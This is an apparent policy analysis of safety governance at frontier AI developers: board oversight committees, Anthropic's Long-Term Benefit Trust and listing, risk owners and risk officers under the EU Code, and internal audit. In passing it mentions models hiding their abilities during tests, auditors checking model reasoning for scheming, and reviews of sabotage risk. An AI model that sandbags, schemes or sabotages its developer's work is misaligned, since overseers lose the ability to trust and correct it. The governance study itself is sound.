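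OpenAI's committee has the clearest powers. In September 2024 the company made it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, added that the committee could review decisions and require reports from leadership. Leaders did not need the committee's approval for their decisions, but the board could overrule them.

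In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. Directors of such a corporation may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for the change. The committee stayed with the foundation and could halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it. Kolter, the committee's chair, was to sit on the foundation's board but only observe the company's. This gave him some distance from the business, though nearly all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards at the time.

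### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before selling shares, an American company must publish a prospectus that describes its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic's prospectus shows how power over its board is divided between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

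The Trust has five trustees. It holds a single share, called Class T, which lets it elect directors but carries no right to profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it thought this legal form insufficient because it permits directors to consider the public interest but makes them answer only to stockholders. The Trust was meant to make directors accountable to others as well, by giving people with no financial stake a say in choosing them.

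Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power over the company's managers. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* similarly interprets the prospectus to mean that the Trust can elect and remove certain directors, but only the board could act against the chief executive.

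The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share a decision to proceed, and the evidence for it, with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board also had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the Trust advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk. *The Filing*, an essay on the website DEV Community, says the Trust can also request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If that is right, the Trust can check some of what managers tell it, but the essay alone is weak evidence.

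#### Who controls the seventh seat

Just before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), lists two directors elected by common shareholders (Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president), one elected by preferred shareholders, and four seats that belonged to the Trust. The Trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one at that point, because one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the right to break ties.

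Accounts of the new arrangement differ. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a news report, reports that the Trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

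If the second version is correct, the Trust and the founders can each block the other's choice for the deciding seat. This would give them a reason to settle on a moderate candidate, but a long disagreement would leave the seat empty. If the chief executive kept the right to break ties after the listing, an empty seat would favour management.

The founders jointly own a company that holds one share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's seats. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven founders directs how that company votes, so four founders who agree can outvote every public investor. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees have a special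 class of shares for such votes, allocated mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Trust would gain power once enough founders had left.

#### The safety and risk committee

The prospectus also describes a safety and risk committee of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, links the committee with Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, whom the Trust appointed to the board. Anthropic now has the kind of committee that Stelling and colleagues were looking for, so their score of 25% is out of date. A committee led by the Trust's directors would also give the Trust's appointments a more direct effect on safety than a vote on the full board does.

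The rest of the board is less independent. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because one group holds more than half of the vote, and Nasdaq exempts such companies from its rule that most directors be independent of management. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. European banking law restricts a similar overlap between chair and chief executive. An executive who chairs the board usually has much influence over its agenda, so the safety committee may need Amodei's cooperation to bring a dispute before all seven directors.

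OpenAI's plans to list its shares offer no comparable detail. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed confidentially, so the public cannot read what it wrote about board oversight. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026).

### The White House accord

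On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In it, the companies promise four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems.
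- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
- **A committee of the board** that oversees the whole arrangement.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), this committee must be "independent". It receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from internal and external auditors and evaluators, and it must ensure that the company fixes any issues they identify.

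This clause is stronger than Commitment 8 in two respects. The committee hears from both the people who run the controls and those who check them, so it could notice if their accounts differed. It must also make sure that the company corrects problems, whereas the Code requires only oversight. The clause does not give the committee authority to delay a release until the company has fixed a serious fault, though one could argue that the duty requires it. As worded, a company could comply by fixing the fault after launch. The clause also leaves "independent" undefined, which matters most at companies whose founders choose the directors.

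Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the voluntary accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two committees could receive reassuring reports based on very different tests.

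The accord's main effect on board oversight is to commit companies that had promised almost nothing. Nine companies scored 10% or less for a board risk committee. Four of them, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the accord, and each will have such a committee if they keep their word. The other five, Amazon, Microsoft, G42, Cohere and Magic, did not sign.

The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices, and the accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the government followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The report's stated subject is much broader than whether the companies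 have set up their committees.

Anthropic's prospectus may be easier to enforce than the accord it signed. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic would take a legal risk by describing a safety committee that did not function. But investors would be suing over their own losses, which may have little to do with the harm the committee was supposed to prevent.

### Whether directors can do the job

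One objection to relying on boards is that most directors know little about AI. A head of research can explain away a worrying result to people who don't understand the test. Companies have responded partly by choosing members with relevant experience. A machine learning professor chaired OpenAI's committee. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, Daniela Amodei pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

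Narasimhan's experience is useful because drug companies often have to decide whether evidence of safety is good enough, and regulators check their decisions. But he cannot use it to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Running Novartis, a large drug company, must also limit the hours he can give to Anthropic. The trustees CNA names are a former central banker, a national security expert and a physicist, and thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

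Most board members can do useful work by asking who ran a test, how long it took and who disagreed with the conclusion, but at least one should know enough technically to recognise a bad answer. The Code does not require overseers to have technical knowledge, except as far as the word "suitable" implies it, and the accord's clause on committees does not mention it.

Directors' dependence on management for information is harder to overcome. The executives who want a release usually also decide what goes into the board's papers. Direct access to staff helps, because a committee that can question evaluators without their manager present may learn about doubts left out of those papers. Auditors' reports help in the same way. The accord provides for reports from several sources, and OpenAI's framework let the committee require information from leadership, but neither gives a junior evaluator an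 obvious way to reach a director.

None of this helps when managers are uninformed themselves, as the Commission's Virkkunen said companies sometimes were about their own agents. Even a committee that demanded every internal report would then not find out in time.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more latitude. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that they can pursue stockholders' returns together with a stated public mission and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so shareholders who later lose money because a model is delayed will find it harder to claim that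 they were not warned.

Being free to put safety first does not give people a reason to do so. Dario and Daniela Amodei each held more than 240 million shares, including some options, in September 2026. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If the share price fell 10% after a cancelled release, each of them would lose about $2 billion, though the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the best argument for having them, but they do not vote on the release.

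Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business pressure. The promise may well be sincere, but it comes from the executive the board is supposed to supervise and gives the directors no new power to hold him to it.

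OpenAI's 2025 restructuring went further on directors' duties. Under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. This removes the legal excuse for putting profit first in those decisions, but it is difficult to prove what a director considered when voting.

Directors of Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have no comparable mandate. American courts rarely second-guess a board's business judgement, so these directors can still refuse a dangerous release on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company. That argument works best for harms that victims could trace to the company and sue over. It gives directors much less reason to stop a model that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe for which nobody could prove the company responsible.

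## Risk owners and the executives who challenge them

Between board meetings, executives decide how much testing a model gets, whether a safeguard is good enough and when to launch. Under the EU Code, the executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither research nor products, monitors how they manage those risks.

### Why research and product heads own the risk

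The owner of a risk has to manage it, and a head of research controls most of the means of doing so, though she also has the most to gain from taking the risk. She decides what goes into a model's training data, who works on safeguards and when the model is ready. A safety executive with no authority over research would have to answer for risks he couldn't reduce, and researchers could treat those risks as his problem. The Code gives no reasons for its choice of owner, but banks make the lending desk answer for bad loans for much the same reasons.

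Risk owners must also delegate duties to gain the presumption of compliance. Samwald and colleagues expect them to give "lower-level responsibilities" to the operational managers of particular research domains or products, and a complex company may need several layers of delegation. This helps because a manager who works with a model every day is likely to notice a problem before an executive does. Under the Code, the executives assign parts of the work but remain responsible for all of it.

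However, a dangerous capability can span several managers' areas of responsibility. One manager may be responsible for a model's knowledge of biology and another for its skill at operating laboratory software. Each could find their own part acceptable, even though the two skills together would help someone make a weapon. Responsibility can also be unclear between research and product teams. If users get around a filter, the head of research can blame the filter, while the head of product can blame the dangerous knowledge in the model.

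Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents. Within 60 days of resolving an incident, a signatory must send the AI Office a final report that analyses its root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The owner may therefore end up managing an inquiry into their own decisions. The monitoring executive could check the analysis, but Commitment 8 does not specifically require this.

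### What the bar on combining roles covers

Samwald and colleagues suggest a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as the monitoring executive. This executive's work includes "conducting risk assessments", which gives them their own evidence. If they only read the results of tests run by the head of research's staff, they would have to challenge the head of research using information from that same team.

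The Code also makes risk owners responsible for managing the assessment process, so their job overlaps with that of the executive who challenges them. A sensible division would be for the executive to run the tests, and for the owner to make time for them and act on the results. The executive must also both support the risk process and monitor it, which is difficult because someone who has spent three months helping to design a safeguard will find it hard to report that it doesn't work.

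The Code bars a head of research or product from monitoring the risks of her own business. This rule would also exclude a chief scientist who runs both research and safety, and probably a chief executive, since he is responsible for the whole business. The Code exempts small firms from the rule.

But the bar applies only to what an executive runs, and it leaves his interests and his career alone. The monitoring executive may:

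- report to the chief executive, who sets his pay and can dismiss him;
- own shares that will rise if the launch succeeds;
- also be the chief financial officer, who may want a release before a share sale even more than the researchers do;
- have run research until last month, or hope to run it next year.

The Code does not give the risk officer the protection from dismissal that banking principles give a chief risk officer. The bar still helps even if he reports to the chief executive. Because he does not work for the head of research, she cannot cut his budget or keep his warning to herself, and any dispute between them goes to the chief executive. The bar helps much less if the chief executive is pressing for the launch.

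### One release decision, from test to record

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 30 June. Under its safety framework, evaluators ask the model 50 questions about making dangerous viruses. If the model answers at least half correctly, the company must restrict the model's biology answers to vetted users before release. Building a vetting system would take six weeks. The head of research owns the risk and the chief risk officer monitors it. Both report to the chief executive.

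On 3 June the evaluators report that the model answered 23 questions correctly, or 46%. This is below the threshold, but with so few questions the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could easily be above half. The score could also be too low because the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic, a real developer, reports on its policy page (2026) that a 2024 review found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had caused it to badly underestimate its models.

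Two days later, the head of research proposes to release the model on schedule without a vetting system. Her proposal gives the score but not the margin of error. It includes approvals from the manager of biology research and the manager of the chatbot, who each looked only at their own part. She relies on their approvals, and they assume she has considered the whole, so perhaps nobody has.

The chief risk officer objects on 8 June. He has the evaluators give the model five attempts at each question and count the best one. It gets 28 right, or 56%, and he writes that the release must wait for the vetting system. He could do this only because he saw the result in time and had the staff and computing power for another test. If he had received the proposal the day before launch, he could have said little more than that he was uneasy, and he might have kept quiet, because a risk officer who objects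 to every launch soon loses the chief executive's attention.

The head of research reasonably responds that an amateur could not tell which of the five attempts was right, so counting the best one exaggerates the danger. The risk officer replies that someone with a little training could tell. Both may be sincere, and the framework sets a threshold without specifying how many attempts the model should get.

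The risk owner and the risk officer take the dispute to the chief executive on 16 June. If launch preparations continue until he stops them, each day he takes to decide favours the release. If the company's rules let only the owner escalate, the objection might never have reached him. He may also have already heard the owner's side at a weekly product meeting that the risk officer doesn't attend.

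On 18 June the chief executive decides to release the model on time, with a filter that blocks most questions about viruses, and to add the vetting system in August. Nobody has tested the filter, and if the 56% counts, the company is breaking its own framework. The Code lets him overrule the risk officer and gives the officer no right to appeal to the board, although the company's own rules might let the board reverse the decision.

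Finally, the company must justify the decision in its Model Report and keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, so leaving out the 56% would probably breach the Code. Leaving out the objection would be easier, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions but the Code does not expressly require them to record who disagreed. Without the risk officer's memo, anyone who examines the case a year later will find two test scores and a filter, but no sign that the chief executive had a written warning when he decided.

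### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the officer's main duties are to propose changes to the policy, oversee its implementation and resources, approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, review major contracts, handle reports of violations, and make judgement calls on what the policy means.

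This makes the officer partly an owner and partly a challenger. Overseeing implementation resembles ownership, while reviewing contracts and handling reports of violations resemble monitoring. But the officer also approves releases, a power the Code does not assign to either role. Someone who has approved a release is in a poor position to challenge it later.

Interpreting the policy also gives an officer power. Anthropic's 2024 review found that the company had replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy without changing the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required a change. The company believed the new tests were better, and they may have been, but an officer could use similar ambiguity to choose the reading that favours a release.

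It therefore matters who holds the post, and the policy does not exclude anyone. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, would take it. According to Fortune (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy, reported to Kaplan. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes Kaplan's current responsibilities as technical research, model evaluation and reducing the risks of advanced AI. If he is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, he could hardly also be the Code's monitoring executive, who must not be responsible for research. Anthropic may have given that role to someone else, since it states in the policy that separate documents cover legal requirements that go further.

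The chief executive and the officer together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, which the Code doesn't give its monitoring executive. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and a chief executive with the power to replace the officer would probably prevail.

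The two executives make this determination when they approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. For models released between reports, the policy's main check is the officer's duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have less chance to intervene beforehand than under the 2025 version, because they now receive decisions promptly after the two executives have made them. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from its rivals' models.

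### OpenAI, Microsoft and G42

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more clearly a challenger. Under the company's 2025 framework, it advised leadership, which made the decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it may review its determinations with the group and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" suggests that this review is optional. If leaders can choose which cases the group sees, they can avoid its objections by not consulting it.

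It is also unclear who now supplies the group with evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. If the team's evaluators did move into research or product teams, the group would rely on evidence from people who work for the executives it is supposed to question.

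The group's role may change again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. This shows that OpenAI can stop work over safety concerns, but the article attributes the pauses only to the company, so it is unclear whether the group asked for them.

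Microsoft's framework separates roles more than the Code does, because product leaders have to persuade the executives responsible for AI governance to approve deployment. However, those executives may delegate the approval. Under the Code, an owner who delegates work remains responsible for it, whereas Microsoft's delegate approves the model in the executive's place. The passages of the framework that SaferAI and METR quote do not limit who the delegate can be, so it might be someone who works closely with the product team.

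G42 gives the job to a Frontier AI Governance Board of senior staff. An ambitious executive will find it harder to pressure a group than a single officer, but each member of a group can also leave it to the others to object. Whether the board challenges anybody depends largely on whether the heads of research and products sit on it.

### Scores for an executive risk officer

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic received 75%, because it alone described a similar post in detail. G42, Microsoft and Cohere received 25% each for mentioning a related role but not fully describing it. The median was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored nothing. The researchers did not credit OpenAI with such a role, presumably because its advisory group does not count as an executive.

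Some companies may have a risk executive but not mention them in the framework. That is a weakness too, because staff would look in the framework to find out whose job it is to question a launch.

Anthropic's high score shows that the company described this officer's post well. It is weaker evidence that the officer is independent of the people who build the models. SaferAI wants the officer to own no risks, but Anthropic's officer approves releases and may also run research.

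### Whether separation costs knowledge

Researchers can reasonably object that nobody understands a new model as well as the people who trained it. They know which skills they tried to teach it, which strange results come from a faulty test, and which safeguards are fragile. A risk officer from outside the research team may raise the alarm over a harmless result and miss a dangerous one. Researchers may also share less with a colleague whose job is to find fault with their work.

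This objection becomes stronger as tests become less decisive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Such assessments depend on the kind of detailed knowledge a model's builders have.

But a subjective assessment is also more easily swayed by the wish to release a model. The usual reply to the objection is that people can advise on a decision without sharing the authority to sign it off. In the invented case, the company needed to hear the head of research explain why counting the best of five attempts might exaggerate the danger, but it did not need her to judge whether her own argument was convincing. She could write the technical analysis, answer questions and tell the chief executive that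 the risk officer was wrong, while someone else signed off.

Separating risk sign-off from research works only if the person who signs can understand the technical advice. A risk officer who needs the head of research to explain every result will usually end up agreeing with her. He needs his own evaluators who have trained large models, and the research teams want to hire the same people. The main cost of separation is therefore paying for expertise twice, since the company can still draw on the builders' knowledge.

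The objection has little force against the Code, which lets the head of research keep control of her risk and even approve the release. The Code only bars her from being her own monitor. The objection applies more to arrangements like Microsoft's, where she must convince someone else.

Under Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports, internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The colleagues' comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can then read criticism that the drafters might have preferred to leave out. If the officer is also the chief scientist, however, one of the two people signing is responsible for the research under review.

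## Internal audit and outside assurance

The internal reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports send their comments to executives. Auditors report to the board, so directors can compare the auditors' account with management's. The EU Code calls this kind of independent reporting "assurance".

### What the Code asks for

For a company to be presumed compliant, Samwald and colleagues expect a chief audit executive, head of internal audit, sub-committee or similar party to tell the board, or another suitable independent body, whether its risk processes are adequate. Outside auditors also provide assurance "as appropriate".

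The Code does not specify how independent the auditor must be. It bars the executive who monitors risk from running research, but it sets no such bar for the person who gives assurance and does not state who appoints or can dismiss them. A safety executive who designed the risk process could therefore tell the board that the process is adequate. The AI Office could object that this is not what auditors mean by internal audit, but the Code relies on that meaning without stating it. The sub-committee is also an odd example, because if members of the board's risk committee formed one, they would in effect be reporting to themselves.

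The Code is stricter about outside tests of models. Qualified independent evaluators must test a model unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for evaluators and found none. If it found none, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. The Code has no comparable rule for outside auditors of the company's risk processes, and Measure 8.1 mentions them only "if available".

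### Following a policy and having one that works

Auditors can check whether a company followed its policy, or whether the policy reduces the risk. In the hypothetical release described earlier, a model correctly answered 23 of 50 questions about dangerous viruses, just below the level at which the company had to restrict access. An auditor who checked only compliance might well report no faults after confirming that the evaluators had asked all 50 questions, the score was below the threshold and the right people had signed.

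An auditor who checked effectiveness would ask whether 50 questions were enough to distinguish a score of 46% from one of 50%. They were not, because narrowing the margin of error to four percentage points would take about 600. The auditor would also ask why the framework did not fix the number of attempts per question, and whether anyone had tested the filter the company relied on instead of restricting access.

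Compliance still matters, because a good policy does nothing if staff ignore it. Gomez and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX case, in which auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, a failure that contributed to fatal accidents. Investigators of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax found that the company had risk registers and written incident-handling policies but had not fixed known software weaknesses, which the attackers used. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed the problem at either company.

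The Code requires the yearly assessment of the Safety and Security Framework to cover both the Framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. The assurance responsibility in Measure 8.1 mentions only adequacy, so a company whose auditors check only compliance has probably not given its board the assurance that the Code describes. The Code does not specify who carries out the yearly assessment. The risk owners could therefore do it themselves, and the auditors might be the only people without a stake in the result.

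Compliance is easier to audit than effectiveness because the auditor needs less technical knowledge and can usually give a clear answer. Experts disagree about how to test frontier models, so an auditor who examines effectiveness may have to report that nobody knows whether a safeguard is adequate. Directors need to hear that, especially if management's papers describe the safeguard as proven.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

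The argument for internal audit at frontier AI companies goes back to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). Schuett uses the term for the third line of the three lines model, which is independent of senior management. Many people use it more broadly for any audit carried out by a company's own staff, so a safety team that tests its own model could claim to have done one. A company with only a safety team does not have an internal audit function in Schuett's sense.

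He argues that frontier developers need the function because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because it is hard to stop a model from causing harm after release. Auditors could find ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies offer only moderate support for his case, because well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for good auditors, and because auditors can learn from past frauds but not from AI catastrophes that have not happened.

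Schuett concedes that audits add friction and that they depend on skilled auditors who are not under the influence of senior managers. He calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient.

The usual protection against capture is the reporting line. NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control* describes a British code of practice, begun in 2013 after the financial crisis, under which chief internal auditors report primarily to the chair of the audit committee and secondarily to the chief executive. The code also gave them the right to attend executive committee meetings, where they can hear about plans before anyone writes them up for the board. This reporting line protects auditors less at a company whose founders control the board, because the directors they report to may also depend on the founders.

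### How an audit function could work

Gomez and colleagues wrote their December 2025 paper partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8. They divide what auditors could examine into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; filters and refusals | Quickly | High | High |
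| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of model weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

An audit at any one level leaves something out. An audit of a model's refusals cannot show whether a thief could copy its weights. An audit of monitoring can show whether the company would notice users getting around its safeguards, but not how often they succeed. An audit of governance can establish that the right committee approved a release, but not that the test results it saw were sound.

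The chief audit executive ranks the company's risks, lists the processes meant to control them, and proposes which processes to audit over the next year. The board or one of its committees approves the plan, so a head of research cannot quietly keep auditors out of her department. In the paper's sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests of its models' hacking skill, 100 on its filters and 80 on its response to incidents. These three audits total 280 days, which is more than one person works in a year.

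Gomez and colleagues also give a hypothetical finding, in which a company's incident logs keep too little of the conversations that led to misuse because the system deletes them before investigators arrive. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days, and name the team that must make the change. The fault is easy to fix, but evaluators who tested only the model would not have found it.

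#### Who does the auditing

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. Its own auditors know the company well and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Auditors who come from the safety team need a cooling-off period first, because they may otherwise audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs to take sensitive information out of the company and may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services.

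Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement for frontier developers because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and still get outside expertise. A company can start with a different arrangement. The British bank Monzo had fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed arrangement, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

#### How often

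Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Professional standards require auditors to reassess risks at least annually, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing the audit plan every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic updates the minimum for frontier developers. They point out how quickly the threat from cyberattacks changed in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing attacks that used its model, and in November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work.

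They recommend different audit intervals for different subjects. Auditors could examine governance once a year, and return to the riskiest model tests every three or six months after an incident or a jump in capability. Auditors in other fields already respond to sudden problems with rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks but give less assurance. Software could also check some controls continuously, such as whether the company's systems log every use of an unreleased model, though the software itself would then need to be audited.

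#### What auditors may see

An auditor who sees more can reach firmer conclusions, but each extra person with access to a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is fairly safe to share and essential for auditing governance. Procedural information shows how the company intends a control to work, and an attacker could use some of it. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and shows what staff do in practice. Technical information includes test results, system logs and the weights themselves.

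Auditors who lack operational information can judge a control only by its documentation, and those who lack technical information can offer little or no assurance about models. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state that their assurance is limited, so that directors do not think the safeguards were checked when only the documents were.

Companies can also give auditors restricted access. OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of two of its models, for a limited time and at a limited rate, to look for scheming. An auditor might also work in a secure room at the company and take only notes when leaving.

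#### Working with outside evaluators

Internal auditors and outside evaluators can easily duplicate each other's work, or each assume that the other has covered a problem. Schuett points to the Combined Assurance Framework for coordinating the two. At a frontier developer, the evaluators could test the model while the auditors check whether the company gave the evaluators the right version, enough time and honest answers.

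Internal audits would be useful because outside reviewers often rely on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and rated how strong the evidence was in different areas. An internal auditor with access to the underlying records could have checked those answers.

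### What companies have promised

Internal audit was among the weakest areas in SaferAI's assessment of the twelve safety frameworks. The table gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for internal audit and for outside audit or review.

| Company | Internal audit | Outside review | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | The company's general internal audit applies to the framework |
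| G42 | 25% | 90% | Internal audits and yearly outside audits of compliance; outside advice on assessments |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Internal compliance reviews; an outside review of procedures about once a year |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Governance reviews by an unnamed body; possible use of outside experts |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Reviews of its own adherence; possible access for outsiders |
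| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and misuse its models |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and Nvidia also scored 0% on internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve companies. Microsoft scored highest, but it is unclear whether its auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. G42 scored just 25% because its internal auditors would check compliance, not whether its controls work.

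Anthropic's outside review had the same limitation. It was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had tested a model on schedule but not that the test was adequate. OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach. It wanted outsiders to examine the substance of its security and safeguards but did not promise an audit of whether it followed its own framework.

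Some promises became weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in its August framework it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders access to unredacted documents. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion. Signatories of the EU Code have since accepted that evaluators control their own publications, which goes further than the frameworks did.

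These scores may be out of date for Anthropic, which has since replaced its policy, and for OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The essay *The Filing* claims that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports. If so, a reviewer could now examine the company's reasoning about risk as well as its procedures.

### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company may outsource this work, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. The rule is a useful precedent because it covers risk management in general and shows that large companies can afford an internal audit function.

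But it does not bind most frontier developers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and now Anthropic all trade on Nasdaq, which proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it the same year. Large Nasdaq companies commonly have internal auditors anyway, partly because American law requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. Because that law concerns the accuracy of accounts, an audit department built to meet it may employ many accountants but nobody who has examined a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk.

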